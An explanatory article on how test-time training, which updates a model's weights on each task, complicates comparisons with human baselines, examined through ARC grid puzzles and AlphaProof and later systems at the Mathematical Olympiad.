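# Human baselines when AI models receive test-time training on each task

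## What test-time training changes in a comparison between people and models

Test-time training continues a machine-learning model's training after its release, using material from the task it is about to answer. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned and determine its output, usually by a small amount and for a short while. The model that answers, called the adapted model, is therefore slightly different from the one its developers released. Most agents built on language models have frozen weights, so they can pick up information about a task only through their prompt. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which proposes a memory system for such agents, attributes the use of frozen weights to the cost and complexity of continual updates.

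Researchers often compare a model's score with human scores, most of which came from people who saw the task once, under a time limit. A model that receives test-time training has, in effect, practised. A student who worked through forty variants of a question before answering it would not get the same credit as one who was seeing it for the first time. But the comparison was uneven even without test-time training, because people learn as they go through a test, while a frozen model carries nothing over from one question to the next.

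### What counts as training on the task

A frozen model can do better on a hard task in several ways. It can reason for longer, writing out more intermediate steps before answering. It can use notes, such as a record of earlier attempts that the surrounding software adds to the prompt. Its operators can also sample N answers and keep the best, a method known as Best-of-N. In plain Best-of-N, the attempts are independent, so later attempts don't benefit from earlier ones.

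*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, offers a formula that keeps these apart. Write θ for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them (notes, saved procedures) and e for new experience. One step of learning is then

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

where U is the rule that turns experience into changes. For a frozen model θ′ = θ, and all the learning goes into s. Test-time training changes θ. Longer reasoning and Best-of-N need not change either one.

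A model can improve a lot from notes alone, so a frozen model with good notes is hardly a novice. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model through 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. With nothing carried over from earlier tasks, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its earlier attempts in the prompt raised that to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. The experiment measured how lessons from earlier tasks carry over to the next one, so it gives little evidence of how much weight updates can help a model that trains on the scored task itself. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), frozen models with an external memory and feedback on their results solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

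### Dynamic evaluation

Test-time training predates today's language models. In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) built a network that predicts the next word of a text. They noted that if a new person's name appeared repeatedly in the test text, a network with fixed weights would give it a tiny probability every time. They therefore let the network keep training as it read the test text, in a single pass. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 151 to 128 for a combination of three networks. On one speech-recognition test, however, the updated networks got 16.3% of words wrong, compared with 15.5% for the static ones, probably because the sentences in that test did not follow one another.

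Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) refined the procedure in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*. They cut the test text into short segments. The model predicts the first segment with its original weights and is scored on it, and then one training step adjusts the weights toward that segment. The model predicts the next segment with the adjusted weights, and so on to the end. Each update also pulls the weights partway back to their original values, so that old adjustments fade. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity dropped from 66.1 to 44.3 for the stronger of two models. The score remains valid because the model never trains on a word before predicting it.

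Then the technique went out of fashion. *Dynamic Evaluation*, a reference page on the method, attributes this to a preference for models that are simple to deploy and for throughput over quality, and suggests that tasks requiring cognitive flexibility might bring it back. Similar methods have since returned. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment and describes the area as growing fast. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) applies a close relative of the 2010 procedure to current models, resetting the weights for each document.

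### Three ways to train on a task

Dynamic evaluation trains on text that the model has already predicted. Newer methods manufacture training material out of the task before the answer is due. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, give the general recipe: start from the original weights θ₀, build a small temporary training set D from the task, adjust the weights to reduce the model's error on D, and answer with the result. (Some researchers also use "test-time training" for networks whose fast-changing internal state plays the part of weights while they read. That is a related but separate idea.)

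When a task comes with worked examples, the obvious method of test-time training is supervised training on altered copies of those examples. For example, a puzzle might have three solved pairs, each an input with its output, and a fourth input to solve. Akyürek and colleagues hide the output of one solved pair, show the model the other two pairs, and train it to produce the hidden output. They repeat this for each pair and with the pairs in different orders. If the inputs are grids, they also flip them, rotate them and swap their colours to make new training tasks with the same underlying structure, up to 250 per puzzle. After a few steps of training, the model tries to solve the fourth input, whose answer was not used in training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, the method raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% with ten examples per task. It had a larger effect on the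 grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for test-time training by leaving the model's original weights unchanged and training only a small add-on, called an adapter. The model adds the adapter's effect to that of its original weights. The adapter contains far fewer numbers than the model because it represents each change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables.

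Many problems arrive without worked examples. If a program can check answers, though, the model can write its own practice problems and train on them by reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and its weights shift toward the attempts that scored well. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, did this with questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest. For each exam question the model writes a tree of simpler relatives, up to three levels deep. From the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), for instance, one branch runs down through 1/(x² + 1) to 1/x². The model tries each variant several times, and a program checks every attempt numerically near five randomly chosen points and gives it a reward r. The training rule then compares attempts at the same variant with one another, and attempt i gets the weight

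Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

so that an attempt better than its siblings pulls the model toward itself and a worse one pushes it away. The tuned model answers the exam question, and the researchers restore the original weights before the next question.

On the 2025 qualifying exam, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on integrals in general scored 73%. With extra practice for each question, it scored 90%. Simonds and Yoshiyama give 15–30% as typical human performance. However, no single set of weights scored 90%, because a newly tuned copy of the model answered each question. Each copy had first practised on related questions with a checker available, which a person can't do during an exam. The same approach can run on a far larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*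 that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each Mathematical Olympiad problem it solved.

The model can also practise on the problem itself, without variants. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) do this for problems where a program can give each attempt a continuous score, such as the speed of a piece of code. In each round, the model writes 512 candidate solutions, the program scores them, and training shifts the weights toward the best ones. The next round builds on some of the more promising candidates so far. After 50 rounds, the researchers keep the best solution. Because only that solution counts, they train the model to maximise log E[exp(βR)], where R is the reward and E is the average over attempts, instead of the average reward that reinforcement learning usually maximises. This expression gives exponentially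 more weight to high-scoring attempts, and as β grows it comes closer to rewarding only the maximum.

As a control, Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the frozen model the same 25,600 attempts and keep the best one. A gain over this control can't be explained by the number of attempts alone. But the control doesn't show whether the gain comes from updating the weights or from reusing earlier candidates, because Best-of-N does neither. For questions that no program can grade, *TTRL* (2025) has the model answer the same test question many times and treats the majority answer as correct when assigning rewards.

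Developers usually discard the weight changes from test-time training afterwards. The ARC puzzle solver described in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) starts every puzzle from the same base model and trains for 12 to 51 seconds on one graphics card. Mirtaheri and colleagues reviewed earlier methods and found that most train for one task or a fixed set of tasks and then reset, though some recent systems keep updating one set of weights across a stream of tasks. A model that is reset loses what it learned before the next task, while a person who solves a puzzle keeps at least some of what they learned.

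### Four human reference points

A score of 60% on a new test means little without knowing how people do on it. A human baseline, the measured score of people on the same task, shows how hard the test is and gives some idea of whether a machine could do work that people do now. Safety policies use the same kind of comparison when they set an expert-level threshold, which a model crosses by matching human experts.

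"Human" can mean people in very different positions, and four of them matter here:

- A first-run baseline comes from people who meet the task for the first time and attempt it once.
- A practised baseline comes from people who had time or trials to learn the task before anyone scored them.
- An expert baseline with a time budget comes from specialists who get a fixed number of working hours on a problem in their own field.
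- A record baseline is the best known result by any person, such as the winning entry in a contest.

All four can exist for the same task and differ widely. A learning curve plots score against the practice, time or money spent. A first-run baseline sits near the left end of an ordinary person's curve, while a record usually sits far along an exceptional person's. Readers can't tell from a phrase like "typical human performance" where on the curve a score falls.

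Advice on comparing people and models has tended to assume a machine that does not practise. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* asks researchers to recruit participants who are new to the task and to give people and algorithms the same trials, as closely as possible. These requirements are compatible when the model is frozen. If the model trains on each trial before answering it, both sides may still face the same trials, but only the people are new to them. This creates a risk that *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes from the researcher Firestone, who distinguishes performance (what the test records) from competence (what the person or machine is capable of). If testers administer a task differently to people and machines, the two can perform unequally despite equal competence.

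### People learn during the test

People score higher on a cognitive test the second time they take it, which psychologists call the retest effect. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of methods for generating test questions, puts the average gain at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the second test is identical, and at 0.22 to 0.23 when it is an alternate version. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations moves an average test-taker to about the 65th percentile of first-timers. When the new questions differ only superficially from the old ones, the gain is often almost as large as with the identical test, which is relevant when comparing people with a model trained on flipped and recoloured copies. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* reports that scores rise until about the third sitting and then seem to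 level off.

People also learn within a sitting. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* points out that they may improve their strategies from item to item. A frozen model without notes answers question 50 with the same weights it had for question 1, and if its operators clear the prompt between questions, nothing carries over. The usual comparison between first-time human participants and a frozen model therefore already favoured the people in this one respect. How much it favoured them on any particular benchmark is hard to say, because the retest figures measure gains between sittings.

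Test-time training prepares a model intensively for each puzzle, but a model that resets afterward keeps nothing it learned from the others. A person working through fifty puzzles gets a little better at that kind of puzzle, without special preparation for any one of them. Test-time training therefore does not simply cancel the person's advantage of learning from one puzzle to the next.

### What can differ between the two sides

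Practice is the most visible difference, but there are usually others. The table compares a typical participant on their first run with a model that trains on its task.

| What can differ | First-run participant | Model with test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | General education, sometimes relevant expertise | Pretraining, often followed by training on similar tasks |
| Practice on the task | None before the attempt | Altered examples, up to hundreds of thousands of variants, or the problem itself |
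| Feedback | Often none until the end | A checker may score every practice attempt |
| Number of attempts | One or a few | Up to 25,600, with only the best kept |
| Elapsed time | Minutes or hours, under a limit | From 12 seconds to three days per task |
| Money | The participant's pay, if any | Computing costs, about $500 per problem for Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| Tools | Often only the test itself | Answer checkers, programs that run code |

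Several of these tend to change at once, which makes it hard to credit a gain to any one of them. *Continual Learning Exam* has a small example with frozen models. Models that failed an assignment got diagnostic feedback and one more submission, and the median gain across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points. The design does not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the second try.

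*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in AI model reports, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. It also asks for any important difference between the human test and the AI test. If a model trains after receiving the question, developers would have to report that training as one of the differences.

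## ARC grid puzzles: a model trained on each puzzle and the average test-taker

A puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by making every object fall. The test-taker works out the rule from the pairs, applies it to a new grid and draws the result. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use up to ten colours, and every cell must be right for an answer to count as correct. François Chollet introduced the collection in 2019, and researchers now call it ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors. It contains 400 training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles, all public, and two hidden sets of 100 puzzles each.

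Each puzzle has its own rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write in *ARC-AGI-2* that it should not be possible to prepare for any puzzle in advance. Test-time training gets around this because the model trains on each puzzle after receiving it.

### How the model prepared

Akyürek and colleagues started from Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it for up to 16,000 steps on puzzles similar to those in ARC. Some came from existing programs that generate new examples of the 400 training puzzles, and others came from 6,426 new programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. After this fine-tuning, the model solved 18.3% of the evaluation puzzles.

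The model then received a separate adapter for each evaluation puzzle, trained in two passes over up to 250 exercises made from altered copies of that puzzle's solved pairs.

Both the altered copies and the separate adapters improved results. On 80 development puzzles, a smaller model with 1 billion parameters solved 29 with the full method, 13 without the altered copies, and 22 when all the puzzles shared one adapter. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training on one ARC puzzle can interfere with training on another because their formats are so similar.

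The adapted model then answered several versions of each puzzle. The researchers made these versions by flipping or rotating the whole puzzle and by changing the order of the solved pairs. They then reversed any flip or rotation in the model's answers. The most frequent answers from each version went into a final vote, and the top two became the submission. The puzzle counted as solved if either answer was right.

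Training on each puzzle, together with the voting, raised the score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% when it started from a stronger fine-tuned model from a system called BARC. Adding BARC's program synthesis component, which writes a short program for a candidate rule and runs it on the new grid, raised the score to 61.9% (the paper's results table prints 62.8%). Akyürek and colleagues describe this as matching average human performance, which they give as 60.2%. Without program synthesis, the adapted BARC model was about seven points below that average.

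### Where the human figure comes from

The 60.2% comes from *H-ARC* by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024). They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and 946 of them worked on the evaluation puzzles. Participants earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus. They solved one easy puzzle as a tutorial and then usually received five random puzzles, with no time limit per puzzle. They had three attempts at each puzzle and after each attempt learned only whether it was right. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle.

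| Who or what answered | Answers allowed | Score on the public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People in H-ARC | One | 47.8% |
| People in H-ARC | Two, with feedback after the first | 60.2% |
| People in H-ARC | Three, with feedback after each | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | Two | 18.3% |
| The same model with training on each puzzle and voting | Two | 47.1% |
| BARC's model with training on each puzzle and voting | Two | 53.0% |
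| BARC's model and program synthesis combined | Two | 61.9% |

Akyürek and colleagues were right to use the human score for two attempts, since their system also had two answers. The conditions still differed slightly. A person who got the first answer wrong was told so and could look at the puzzle again, whereas the model submitted both answers together, the second being the runner-up in a vote. A model doesn't need to be told that its first answer is wrong, because the second only counts in that case and can be chosen on that assumption. But for a person, learning of the mistake is a reason to rethink, and second attempts added more than 12 points to the human score.

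LeGris and colleagues report gains only from one attempt to the next on the same puzzle. They do not report whether people did better on their fifth puzzle than on their first, but five puzzles leave little room for that kind of learning, so their results are close to a pure first-run baseline.

The human average is also fairly uncertain. Of the 946 people who worked on evaluation puzzles, 242 left before finishing. The two-attempt score would be 52.4% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 65.4% if they had solved every one. The adapted model's 53.0% lies just inside that range, though LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic. They also warn that the average comes from Mechanical Turk workers at a particular rate of pay and might differ with other people or incentives.

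Individual scores varied widely around the average. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, given three attempts, and about a sixth solved none. For 97.8% of the puzzles, at least one person found the answer within two attempts. On one of the hidden sets, two testers scored 97% and 98%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's ARC competition, says they solved every puzzle between them. "Human performance" on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore mean a score near 60% or near 98%, depending on whose scores are used.

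### Thirty seconds or seven minutes

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, states that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Participants in H-ARC spent an average of 6 minutes and 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation puzzles. That included time spent drawing the answer, which averaged 235 cells, and describing the rule in words. To isolate the thinking time, LeGris and colleagues added up the pauses of at least five seconds in successful runs, excluding the writing, and got 1 minute and 37 seconds. Thirty seconds therefore looks low for the evaluation puzzles, though it may be realistic for easier ones.

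Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card to train on and answer 100 puzzles, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle. That is about 14 times the 30-second human figure but close to the average time per attempt in H-ARC, so whether the model was slower than people depends on which human timing one accepts.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of practice, though, since a graphics card can process many exercises in a minute. A person sees two to seven solved pairs and starts drawing, apparently without needing further practice. The model, already fine-tuned for thousands of steps on other puzzles, worked through up to 500 exercises (250, each done twice) made from altered copies of those same pairs. The copies added almost no information about the rule. The little they added came from the researchers' knowledge that an ARC rule usually still holds when the grids are rotated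 or recoloured.

### What the match establishes

The match in accuracy holds for these 400 puzzles but may not extend to new ones. The 80 development puzzles came from the same evaluation set, so Akyürek and colleagues had partly tuned their method to it. They also note that the puzzles were public, so Llama 3 may have seen some during its original training. On a hidden set, their combined system scored 47.5%, a figure that ARC Prize (2024) also lists. That could mean the public score was inflated, the hidden puzzles are harder, or both. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden puzzles had no official human baseline collected under consistent conditions. It is therefore unknown whether the system matched the average person on the hidden set.

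The preparation was plainly unequal, since the people had one tutorial puzzle. The model's fine-tuning on similar puzzles can be defended as a substitute for the lifetime of looking at objects that people bring to ARC. The puzzles rely on basic knowledge from that experience, such as that things persist, have edges and can be counted. A language model reads each grid as rows of digits and has to acquire this knowledge somewhere. This defence does not cover the training on each individual puzzle, because the model had already been fine-tuned when it scored 18.3%, before that training.

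ARC was meant to measure learning speed. Chollet's 2019 paper treated intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its performance on any particular task. By that standard, equal accuracy after very unequal practice is weak evidence that a model and a person are equally intelligent. A proper comparison would need a learning curve for each, and H-ARC has only three points on the human curve, at one, two and three attempts.

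Equal scores also do not imply that people and models solve the puzzles in the same way. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which compares people with reasoning models on a related set of puzzles, criticises treating accuracy as a good proxy for competence. H-ARC provides a small example. Wrong answers from two systems built on frozen language models were about as far from the correct grid as people's wrong answers, but they tended to be different answers.

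### Small models that start from nothing

Llama 3 was trained on a large amount of text before it was given any grids, so its total preparation is hard to quantify. Several developers have since skipped the text and trained small models from scratch on ARC puzzles alone.

CompressARC relies entirely on test-time training. It trains a new network on each puzzle, with no earlier training and no other data. ARC Prize reports that it scores roughly 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. Because each network learns about ARC only from one puzzle's few example pairs, it is a closer counterpart to a first-time participant than Llama 3 was, although it lacks the participant's basic knowledge of objects.

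*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a developer known as mvakde, describes a small model that trains on many puzzles together, including the solved pairs of the evaluation puzzles. Training takes an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and training and answering together cost 67 cents. When the same model trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%, so more than half of its score depended on what it learned from other puzzles. H-ARC's participants had only five puzzles each, which gave them little chance to learn from other puzzles.

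Critics objected that this was training on the test. mvakde replies that the model never saw the answers to the test grids. An earlier version did train on the unsolved test grids, which mvakde considers fair because ARC always provides them. mvakde accepts, with some qualifications, the criticism that training on all the test puzzles at once is unrealistic. A person in the same position could study the worked examples for the whole exam before answering the first question.

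Small models have since scored much higher. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model that trained from scratch and answered the public evaluation puzzles in a little over four hours on one H100 graphics card. A faster version scored about 44% in 17 minutes. The same approach scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats the grids as pictures. Its vision model, trained only on ARC data and then again at test time, reaches 60.4%. Hu, too, presents the result as closing the gap to average human performance.

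One set of results comes close to separating the effect of test-time training from what the model could do before it. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* lists a 50-million-parameter model at 9.0% before test-time training and 47.75% after it. But some of the gain must come from extra candidates, because the lower score uses one plain answer per puzzle and the higher score uses two answers chosen from 128 candidates on altered versions of the puzzle.

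### ARC-AGI-2 and the scores of late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the format of the first collection, but its rules have several interacting parts or steps that depend on one another. This time the organisers ran their own human study, in which Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room in 90-minute sessions and paid them $115–150 plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Participants made about 26 attempts per session on average, so they had far more opportunity than H-ARC's participants to improve as they went.

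The study supports several human scores. People succeeded in 62% of attempts across all the candidate puzzles, many of which the organisers later dropped. Chollet and colleagues also give 66% when they count individual test grids and 75% when they average by puzzle. The public leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle. The organisers guaranteed this result by removing every puzzle that didn't meet that standard. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the leaderboard misleading and calculates an average person's score as about 53%. It also points out that participants had a fixed 90 minutes and were paid per solved puzzle, so they could earn the most by skipping hard ones, and the study may understate what they could have done with more patience.

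Reported solving times also differ. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 5 minutes per puzzle, while Chollet and colleagues report 2.7 minutes. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people, uses a range from 1.45 minutes at the 10th percentile to 19.93 minutes at the 90th.

Both collections are now close to solved, and newer systems have surpassed the scores of Akyürek and colleagues. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. High scores came slightly later in the foundation's annual competition, which uses hidden puzzles. Its 2025 winner combined artificial training puzzles with test-time training and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The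 best, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model entry, scored 91.25%. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

Commercial models with high scores may also have trained on similar puzzles before the test, even if their weights stay fixed during it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, using up to millions of puzzles. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC, yet its reasoning referred to the numbers by the correct ARC colours.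 This training happens before release, so a report that covers only what the model did after receiving the puzzle would omit it.

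## The 2024 Mathematical Olympiad: days of training per problem against 4.5-hour sessions

The human scores on ARC came from people who were new to the puzzles, whereas contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have usually prepared for years. Some train for thousands of hours, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Each country sends up to six school students, who have 4.5 hours for three problems on each of two days. Every problem requires a full proof and is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The medal thresholds therefore provide a baseline for experts working under a time limit, who know this kind of problem very well but have not seen the particular problems before.

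Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored in the silver-medal range on the 2024 Olympiad problems. AlphaProof trained for days on each problem it solved.

### How AlphaProof trains on one problem

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof starts from a formal statement of what is given and what must be proved. The user then applies tactics until nothing is left to prove. Each tactic is a short command that changes the remaining goal, for instance by splitting it into two smaller ones.

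A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search uses these outputs to decide which partial proofs to extend. Before the contest, the network had learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs and then practised on about 80 million formal problems. A language model had produced these by translating about a million ordinary problems, often in several versions. Hubert and colleagues put the cost of the practice at about 80,000 TPU days. (A TPU is Google's chip for machine learning, and a TPU day is one chip running for a day.)

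When search alone fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof practises on variants of it by reinforcement learning, as LADDER did with integrals:

1. Experts write the target problem as a formal statement in Lean.
2. Google's language model Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations, analogous problems and lemmas that might help in a proof. A program adds more by systematically altering the assumptions or the goal. Promising variants then serve as seeds for further ones, for up to 15 rounds. The result is hundreds of thousands of distinct variants.
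3. A copy of the trained network attempts the target and its variants. For each attempt, the system picks at random whether to look for a proof or a disproof.
4. Lean checks the results. The system discards failed attempts and trains the network on the steps of successful ones.
5. The updated network tries the target and its variants again. The cycle repeats until it proves the target or the computing budget runs out.

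The network can also learn from the steps used to disprove a false variant. Lean checks the proofs, so the network never trains on an invalid one.

### What the extra computing bought

Hubert and colleagues measured the gains on formal-imo, a set of 258 past IMO problems that excludes geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | Method | formal-imo solved | Putnam problems solved |
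|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Test-time training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Test-time training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The figures don't show how much of the gain from 43.7% to 58.3% came from changing the weights, because the computing budget also grew a thousandfold and there is no search-only result at 50 or 500 TPU days to compare with. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained about four points on formal-imo for every tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, it would have reached about 52% at 50 TPU days and 56% at 500, not far below the results with training. An extrapolation that long is shaky, and search may well have levelled off sooner.

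On the benchmarks, the network also trained on variants of many target problems at once, so practice for one may have helped with another. The gains also varied by subject. With test-time training, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the algebra and number theory problems in formal-imo but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

### Four problems out of six

Google DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's general training and fixed its settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5 was so awkward to formalise that they did not manage it on the first day.

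Hubert and colleagues defend this help by pointing out that contestants can also receive the problems in their own language. The comparison is a bit generous, because a contestant's translation is still ordinary prose, while AlphaProof received each problem in the formal language it had to write the proof in. The help probably didn't decide the result, because in a side experiment Google DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalised Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

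AlphaProof also had help with finding answers. Four of the problems asked for something unknown, such as all functions with a certain property, so AlphaProof needed a candidate answer before it could attempt a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated 500 candidate answers, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. Contestants also guess answers and rule out bad ones, but doing so uses up their exam time.

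AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training on each. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. The geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Two former IMO gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the four proofs and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 points. That was one point short of the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The scoring was in one respect harder on the machine, because an incomplete Lean proof scores nothing, while a contestant can get a point or two for partial progress. One such point on either combinatorics problem would have been enough for gold.

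### Gowers's objection

AlphaProof took more than 60 hours on some of the problems, while contestants had nine hours for all six, according to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024). Gowers, who had graded the proofs, wrote that people with that much time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher". He added that the result was still well beyond what earlier theorem provers could do, and that the times would probably come down.

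Hubert and colleagues accept that AlphaProof took far longer than the contest allows, but reply that even the most advanced earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest past IMO problems. This is a good defence of AlphaProof as an advance in automated proof, which Gowers had already granted, but it doesn't answer his point about people. The silver-medal comparison is between what a machine can do in days and what students can do in hours, and nobody knows where the medal thresholds would be if the students also had days.

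### Are extra hours equivalent to training on variants?

It isn't clear that giving contestants the same number of hours as AlphaProof, as Gowers's remark suggests, would make the comparison fair. AlphaProof spent its days training, and a student with three days might not be doing the same thing.

A student given three days would also learn from working on the problem, to some extent. People learn as they think, so extra hours give them both more time to search for a solution and more practice on the problem. Hubert and colleagues took the idea of solving variants from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a guide to mathematical problem-solving for people. Someone stuck on a problem tries a small case, drops a condition or recalls a similar problem, then uses what they learned on the original. The main difference is scale, since no student could work through hundreds of thousands of variants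 in three days.

Contestants' years of preparation correspond to AlphaProof's general training on 80 million problems, rather than to its test-time training. Both took place before the contestants or AlphaProof had seen the contest problems, whereas the days of test-time training came after AlphaProof had received them. *IMO 2025* (2025), a personal blog post about the following year's contest, argues that the imbalance in general preparation favours the machines, because students achieve their results without exposure to the whole internet or immense computing resources.

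However, the two kinds of preparation differ less sharply than this suggests. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts and have somewhat similar themes. A well-trained contestant may therefore have practised on a very similar problem years before the exam, and may already know some of what AlphaProof had to learn during its days of training. That weakens Gowers's objection a little, but AlphaProof's 80 million practice problems probably included very similar ones too.

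Extra hours therefore seem to be the nearest human equivalent of test-time training, since a person can only specialise in a problem after seeing it. A baseline measured with extra hours would differ from the medal thresholds because contestants would also have had time to learn about the particular problem. How much they would gain is uncertain. A student who had nearly finished a proof when time ran out would benefit a lot, while one who had missed the key idea might still miss it after three days.

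### Gold within contest time

The difference in elapsed time largely disappeared over the next two years. As far as their developers have disclosed, most of the faster systems did not train on the contest problems.

| System | Contest | Result | Elapsed time | Weight updates on the contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 points | Up to three days per problem | Yes, in AlphaProof |
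| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 points | Within 4.5 hours per session | None described |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 35 points | Hours of reasoning | None described |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | 2025 | Five of six problems | Not stated | Yes |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 2026 | 30 points | Proofs ready within 100 minutes | No |
| Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 2026 | 42 points each | Within a set limit | Not disclosed |

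In 2025, Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which reasons in ordinary language and read the official problem texts without translation into Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit by exploring many possible solutions in parallel. Its preparation included reinforcement learning on proofs and other multi-step problems, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The solutions and hints resemble what a coach gives a student before the exam. IMO officials confirmed that the system's answers were correct but did not check how it had produced them.

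OpenAI's experimental model also solved five problems in ordinary language. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, based on an interview with the developers, attributes the breakthrough to letting the model reason for hours instead of seconds. Giving a model more time to think without changing its weights is closer to the extra time Gowers had imagined for the students than to AlphaProof's training on each problem.

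Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, solved as many problems as the other two, but it wrote its proofs in Lean and used test-time training. According to *Aristotle* (2025), a report by Harmonic's team, a language model drafts an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas. A search guided by a model with over 200 billion parameters then tries to prove the lemmas in Lean. If the main problem remains unsolved, Harmonic retrains the model on the records of those searches and tries again. Aristotle learns mostly from its own attempts at the problem and its proposed lemmas, whereas AlphaProof practised on variants written for the purpose.

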